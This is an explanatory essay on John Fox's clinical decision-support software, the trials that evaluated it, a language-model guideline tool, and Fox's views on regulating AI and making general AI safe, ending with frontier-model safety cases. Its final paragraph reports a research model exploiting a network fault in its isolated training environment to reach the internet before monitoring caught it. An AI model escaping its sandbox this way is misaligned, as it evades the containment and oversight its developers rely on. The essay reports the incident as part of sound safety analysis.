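All three trials measured doctors' performance by their agreement with experts or guidelines, which is reasonable as long as the guideline is good. GRAIDS, a later program for assessing inherited cancer risk, shows what can happen when it isn't. Emery also led this work and drew on the RAGs studies, but the software used Cyrillic's technology and Fox was not an author. GRAIDS therefore provides evidence about computer advice in general practice, but little about PROforma.

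In *The GRAIDS Trial*, Emery, Morris and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 45 general practice teams to two groups. In 23 practices, one or two clinicians learned to use the software and saw the patients who were worried about their family history. The other 22 received a teaching session and guidelines by post. This time the patients were real, and staff at a genetics clinic assessed those the practices referred.

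| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals per 10,000 patients per year | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Referrals consistent with the guidelines | 95% | 79% |
| Breast cancer referrals at increased risk, according to the clinic | 77% | 70% |
| Bowel cancer referrals at increased risk, according to the clinic | 56% | 85% |

Doctors followed the guidelines more closely with the software. But the clinic's own assessments showed no overall improvement in whom doctors referred, and the result was worse for bowel cancer. Emery and colleagues blame the bowel cancer guideline, which was less specific than the one for breast cancer. Doctors who applied it rigidly through the software referred people who met its criteria but whose risk was no higher than average.

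The percentages do not reflect the number of referrals, however. The software practices referred many more people, so the clinic confirmed an increased risk in 90 of their assessments, against 40 from the other practices. It also found no increased risk in 42, against 13. The software may thus have found more of the people who needed help, but with many more unnecessary appointments. The trial does not show whether the software missed fewer of them, because the researchers had no data on patients whom the comparison practices decided not to refer.

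Two trials of systems from the PROforma family measured effects on patients' health. One of them, HAVANA, studied people with HIV and involved Retrogram, a program that interprets the genetic profile of a patient's virus and advises on drugs. The 2006 review reports that more patients reached the target level of virus in their blood when their clinicians had both the genetic test and Retrogram. The test was useful in itself, so the software can account for only part of this gain.

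The other trial, in New Zealand, concerned transient ischaemic attacks (TIAs), brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. *Cluster randomized controlled trial of TIA electronic decision support in primary care* (2015) compared 29 clinics that had decision support with 27 that gave their usual care. Its main outcomes were adherence to guidelines and the risk of stroke within 90 days. A follow-up paper, *Impact of General Practitioner Transient Ischemic Attack Training on 90-Day Stroke Outcomes* (2018), states that decision support had improved both adherence and patient outcomes. The trial is the best evidence that such a system can help patients as well as change what doctors do.

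None of these trials tested Fox's safety measures. To find out whether guardian functions prevent harm, for example, researchers would have to compare a system that has them with one that doesn't.

### Sixteen studies

In his recollections of Fox, Wyatt credits PROforma with 16 published studies "showing clinical benefit", some of them randomised. The figure comes from a 16-row table in Fox, South and colleagues (2020), *OpenClinical.net*, which gives an application and a source in each row but no results. The table includes CAPSULE, RAGs, TADS, HAVANA and the TIA trial, but it also includes an internal report, a PhD thesis and two papers whose titles describe building a guideline model. Sixteen is therefore the number of applications, and the number of published studies showing a benefit must be smaller.

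The 2006 review makes the narrower claim that all eight PROforma trials with quantitative results had been significantly positive. One tested LISA, which advises on drug doses for children with leukaemia. Clinicians working on past cases departed from the treatment protocol 37% of the time without LISA and never with it. Fox and colleagues calculate that if each trial had been equally likely to succeed or fail, the chance of eight successes would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.004.

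This calculation rules out luck, but it cannot correct for bias in testing and publication, which is a more likely alternative explanation. Fox co-wrote the papers on RAGs, TADS and LISA, and developers who test their own systems choose the cases, the comparison and the measure of success. Failed projects are also less likely to be published in a journal.

Other systems have a more mixed record. In *Delivering clinical decision support services*, Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010) sorted the systems in an earlier review of trials by what they did. Thirty of the 41 that provided monitoring, alerts and reminders had shown significant benefits, compared with only two of the seven that helped clinicians to frame and make decisions, as Fox's systems do. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, a summary by the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service of a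 meta-analysis of 108 studies, reports that most systems achieve small to moderate improvements in care. PROforma may be better than its rivals, but selective reporting would also produce uniformly positive results in a field like this.

### From trials to clinics

Some of Fox's technology reached ordinary users. InferMed, a company he co-founded, sold a PROforma system called Arezzo and developed Retrogram for the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 2006 Fox and colleagues believed that more than 250 clinicians worldwide were using Retrogram. By 2010 Arezzo supported a service for patients at NHS Direct, the British health advice line, and Arezzo applications were being rolled out nationally in New Zealand. Wyatt records that the publisher Elsevier bought InferMed in 2015.

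Even so, the 2010 paper acknowledges that decision support in general had spread more slowly "than many of us expected". One reason is that these systems are hard to connect to a hospital's existing software. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Deontics, another of Fox's companies, built a system for assessing hospital patients and installed it in an emergency department in Liverpool. *Rapid translation of clinical guidelines into executable knowledge* (Fox, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports that connecting it to the hospital's records and other software was much harder than writing the medical model in PROforma.

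Fox's non-profit venture, OpenClinical, publishes "publets", which are guidelines in a form that a computer can run. An author submits a publet much as a researcher submits a paper to a journal, and independent experts can review it and try it on test cases before publication. Clinicians elsewhere can then adapt it to local conditions. The review would give a knowledge base the outside scrutiny that Fox and Thomson had asked for, and from more than one person.

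Pathfinder, the COVID-19 model, was a test of how fast this could work. The team began on 18 March 2020 and within about three weeks had turned published guidance into a model with eight main decisions, from triage to the choice of a management plan. By the time their paper came out in July, the official guidance had changed significantly. Fox and colleagues describe the model as incomplete and warn that it is not for direct clinical use. They had shown that a small team can write such a model quickly, but clinicians would have had to keep revising it as the guidance changed for it to stay correct.

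The first version of OpenClinical's platform went live at London's Royal Free Hospital in 2013. In August 2026 OpenClinical still offered its library, which had more than 50 examples in its first release, but only for research and review. On its website, OpenClinical described the platform as being in its "launch phase" and prohibited any use that might affect someone's care, except under an ethically approved protocol.

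Larger organisations have taken up the general idea. BMJ Group's undated *BMJ Clinical Intelligence White Paper* advertises a team of knowledge engineers who translate guidelines into "computable evidence" for use with patients, and it cites Fox's COVID-19 paper.

### A language model with the same task

In a newer approach, a language model reads the guideline as ordinary text, so nobody has to translate it into arguments and rules first. One example is Ask Eolas, an addition to an app that staff in about 80% of England's hospitals use to look up their local guidelines. When a clinician types a question about antibiotics, the software retrieves the relevant passages from the hospital's guidelines, and the model writes a short answer with links to them.

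Waldock, Gilchrist and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing quality of antimicrobial prescribing through ‘Ask Eolas’ (language model)*, tested it on simulated cases with 45 clinicians at one London teaching hospital. They randomly divided the clinicians into three groups of 15. All 15 prescriptions in the Ask Eolas group were error-free, compared with 9 of 15 in the group that used the ordinary app and 7 of 15 in the group that had the guidelines as a PDF. A prescription counted as wrong if it departed from the guidelines in any way, even by making the course of antibiotics one day too short. Most of the errors in the PDF group were wrong doses or durations, often because the clinician had misread a complicated flowchart.

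The groups were too small to measure the advantage precisely, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the comparison with the app and 0.002 for the comparison with the PDF. The researchers recruited participants by emailing users of the app, and they acknowledge that their results may be a best case among highly motivated people.

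The clinicians liked the links to the guidelines, and one said that they "helped me trust the answer". But a link is weaker support than an argument in Fox's sense, because a PROforma system works out its recommendation from the arguments it shows on the screen. A link leads to a passage that ought to support the model's answer, and the clinician has to read the passage to find out whether it does.

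To discourage clinicians from simply accepting the model's answer, Waldock and colleagues required those in the Ask Eolas group to reach their own decision before seeing it. This gives a clinician something to compare the answer with, whether or not they open the link. But every prescription in that group was correct, so the trial cannot show how often clinicians would abandon a correct decision when the model gave a wrong answer.

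## What did Fox think about regulating AI and making general AI safe?

Fox and Thomson's safety scheme depended on developers choosing to follow it. By 2014 Fox had concluded that most would not, and he explained why in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser that MIRI published on 4 September that year. MIRI is a non-profit research institute known for warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

Fox said that his group's technology had succeeded in the clinic, but that he had made too little progress in getting active safety management and explicit ethical principles into commercial products. He called this "a serious cause for concern". By then, his group was working on systems that would act with far more autonomy. He thought their dangers were beginning to resemble those discussed in debates about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI outgrows human control.

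### The case for regulation

Fox's argument starts with the ways an AI system could cause harm. Its programmers could make mistakes, its knowledge could lead it to recommend bad practice, or clinicians who relied on it could lose the skills they need to take final responsibility for patients. The loss of skill is probably the hardest to catch with the methods he had proposed, because it builds up over years and no single recommendation causes it.

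Fox argued that people whose work can do this kind of harm owe a duty of care to everyone it might affect. Makers of drugs and medical equipment must show that their products are safe and effective before selling them. Fox had assumed that AI researchers would recognise a similar duty of their own accord, but in the interview he called that assumption "naïve".

Fox first blamed commercial incentives, saying that companies concentrated on getting and keeping customers and that safety "always takes a back seat". He thought that proving an AI product is safe, like proving a drug is safe, costs a great deal and may reveal that it doesn't work very well. So a company that tests its product thoroughly takes on an expense and a risk of bad news that competitors can avoid by skipping the tests.

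He also thought developers were overconfident. They seemed sure that the worst case would not happen, or that dealing with it was somebody else's job. When Muehlhauser asked which catastrophes he had in mind, Fox talked about doctors' mistakes and British and American foreign policy, and referred to some literature on disasters, but he did not describe any accidents caused by software.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) provides better evidence. It describes how Boeing, under pressure from competitors, fitted new engines to its 737 and bypassed certain checks on how they would affect the autopilot. Two of the planes then crashed after nosedives that the pilots could not correct. This supports Fox's premises about commerce and overconfidence, but it supports his conclusion less, since aviation was already heavily regulated.

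Fox concluded that the AI business would probably need regulation "in much the same way as the pharmaceutical business". He advised researchers to lead the discussion so that the rules would be to their liking. This advice is hard to reconcile with his complaint that most AI professionals saw safety as irrelevant to their work or as science fiction. Researchers understand the technology best, but on his account they were also among the people who needed regulating. AI companies now take part openly in that discussion. OpenAI, for example, wants to work with the US Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do.

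### How far is software like a medicine?

A manufacturer with money at stake should not be the only judge of whether its product is safe, and this part of the comparison holds for software as well as drugs.

Approving a decision support system is difficult because the product keeps changing. Its supplier has to edit the knowledge base as medical guidance changes. A drug approved in 2014, by contrast, contains the same molecule today, even if doctors discover new side effects or prescribe it for new illnesses. Requiring a full new approval for every edit would often leave clinicians working from outdated advice, but if edits never needed approval, the original approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

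A drug trial also tests the drug for a particular condition, but nobody could list every condition on which to test a general AI system.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates both medicines and medical devices. It set up an independent commission on healthcare AI, which published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Under one recommendation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, a new model would start work under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation by performing safely. Regulators would then monitor it for as long as it was in use, instead of relying on a single approval. The public could look up a particular device's safety record, including any harm it had caused.

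These proposals keep Fox's demand for outside scrutiny and drop the idea that a product needs to pass only once. They are not yet law, and in September the government had still not responded. Dissatisfaction with the existing rules seems widespread, although people who answer calls for evidence are more likely than most to want change. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses and that 73% of respondents did not think the rules sufficient to ensure safety.

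### Rules for clinical software and for frontier models

The United States has moved away from the pharmaceutical model for much of the software that Fox worked on. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs and devices, explains how it interprets this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software for patients or their carers can still count as a device.

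Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, to qualify, the software must be meant to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), concludes that the latest revision lets more products reach the market without prior FDA review.

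Fox's own programs might well qualify, because they display the arguments for and against each option. He wanted those arguments to be one safeguard among several, but under American law they help exempt a product from another safeguard, independent review before sale. The test also concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could pass even if busy doctors never read the reasons, or if the reasons helped as little as they did in the CAPSULE trial.

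European Union rules are closer to what Fox expected. Under the Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must generally assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death.

Newer laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises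 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The three state laws rely mainly on disclosure, reporting and audits, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's permission before it can sell a drug. Fox was right that regulation would come, but the strictest checks before sale still apply mostly to products with a specific medical purpose, and he was more worried about general systems.

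### Why the usual methods run out

Muehlhauser also asked whether people were likely to find a way to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI that can work across many domains, including on problems its designers did not foresee. Fox expected "a hard road", and recalled that many boilers exploded before high-pressure steam engines had centrifugal governors. His example is slightly wrong, because a governor controls an engine's speed and a safety valve protects its boiler, but engineers do often learn from accidents what a technology needs. Learning this way would be of little help if the first serious accident could be the one MIRI warns about.

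Fox was confident about the safety of simple machines. A household robot or a hospital "nursebot" has so few behaviours that a HAZOP would probably be enough. Where failure is intolerable, developers can add two stricter methods. *Formal specification* means stating in mathematics exactly what a system must do and must never do. In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and reports any that breaks the specification.

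Suppose engineers describe a nursebot with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its brake is on and whether a patient is leaning on it. The nursebot then has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states, and a computer can easily check that the brake is on in every reachable state where a patient is leaning on it. With 100 such facts, the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even that number may be manageable, because engineers have ways to check many states at once. But somebody still has to choose the facts and write the rule to be checked.

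Fox argued that designers cannot write rules for every situation a general AI system will face, because people will expect it to handle situations the designers have not imagined. He added that nobody had yet worked out what "safe" means in computational terms. He saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a "clinical super-intelligence", let alone an AGI working in many fields. Even in surgery, where other researchers expected autonomous robots to become standard, he expected a human surgeon to stay involved for the foreseeable future.

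Fox also suggested that a guarantee might be impossible in principle, but he gave no argument for this. Rice's theorem (1953) might supply one. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But it doesn't rule out a proof for one particular program, and developers could restrict themselves to programs they can prove things about, so the theorem leaves Fox's suggestion open. He still described himself as optimistic, although the reasons he gave all counted against optimism.

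A guarantee is also more than engineers normally demand. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US report on systems such as self-driving cars and medical robots, counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Risk depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Fox and Thomson had similarly asked for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so Fox was holding general AI to a stricter standard than his own clinical software.

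To show that a risk is tolerable, engineers have to identify the possible harms and estimate each one. Fox argued, with some reason, that nobody can do this for a general system. If he was right, a looser standard does not help much.

The National Academies committee behind the report found a similar problem in much narrower systems. A learned component has no written specification apart from its training examples, and it often cannot recognise an input unlike any of them. The best image-recognition program the committee cites mislabels 3% of pictures on a standard test, while a common limit for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion, a rate 30 million times lower. Engineers can make up some of the difference by adding other components, such as a radar that still works when the camera misreads the road. The report describes the field at the end of 2024 and does not focus on chatbots,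 so its figures are limited evidence about the error rates of current language models.

### If human experts are not safe

Near the end of the interview, Fox asked whether anyone could ensure that an AGI is safe if human experts are not. Medicine is so vast that even very experienced doctors make a significant number of errors, and a general medical AI would have to cover the same field.

Some of doctors' mistakes come from tiredness, forgetfulness or a patient record that nobody looked at, and Fox spent his career building software to prevent such mistakes. An AI system need not have those weaknesses, but it shares doctors' difficulty with cases that nobody has seen before, and doctors' track record on those gives less reason for confidence.

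Dobbe would object to the question itself, because it treats safety as something an expert or a program has on its own. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, Dobbe argues that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and software. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, whereas Fox thought soundness was necessary but not sufficient. If Leveson is right, a safe system can contain an unreliable part, as long as something else catches its mistakes.

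Pilots, for example, are fallible, yet according to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years at the 2022 accident rate before being in a fatal accident. So experts who are unsafe on their own can work in a very safe system, and perhaps the same could be true of an AGI.

But the people around the machine have to be able to do their part. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its test driver was looking at a phone. Investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor supervision and for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Dobbe concludes that companies must design the work so that people can supervise the machine. The same applies to the surgeon whom Fox wanted to keep involved.

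In Dobbe's account, whoever controls a process must have a goal, be able to observe the process and act on it, and have a model of how it behaves. A person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of the AI. The National Academies point out that the internal workings of large neural networks are hard to understand and that engineers cannot inspect them for gaps. Dobbe's argument is therefore a good answer to Fox as long as supervisors can predict and stop the machine, but a weaker one for an AGI that outperforms them. Dobbe admits that expecting system safety methods to transfer easily to AI would be naive. He suggests they might help people decide whether to use AI for a task at all, an option Fox did not discuss in the interview.

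### Safety cases for frontier models

Since Fox's death, some AI developers have taken up the safety case, one of the tools he and Thomson recommended. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that standard an "aspirational north star".

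OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and made safety cases part of the company's controls. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

OpenAI describes safety cases as a practice from other safety-critical industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Fox and Thomson also borrowed the idea from established safety engineering, so the similarity between their approach and OpenAI's is not evidence that Fox influenced the company.

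Safety cases may be harder to write for general AI models than for Fox's programs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case concerns deployment "in a given context". A program that recommends antibiotics to cancer patients has such a context, but a general model has millions of users with different purposes. OpenAI doubts that its safety cases can be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

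OpenAI had an example that same month. On 20 September a research model exploited a fault in the network settings of its isolated training environment and gained limited access to the internet. The company's monitoring detected this, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. The designers had foreseen that a model might try to get out, but not the route it took.
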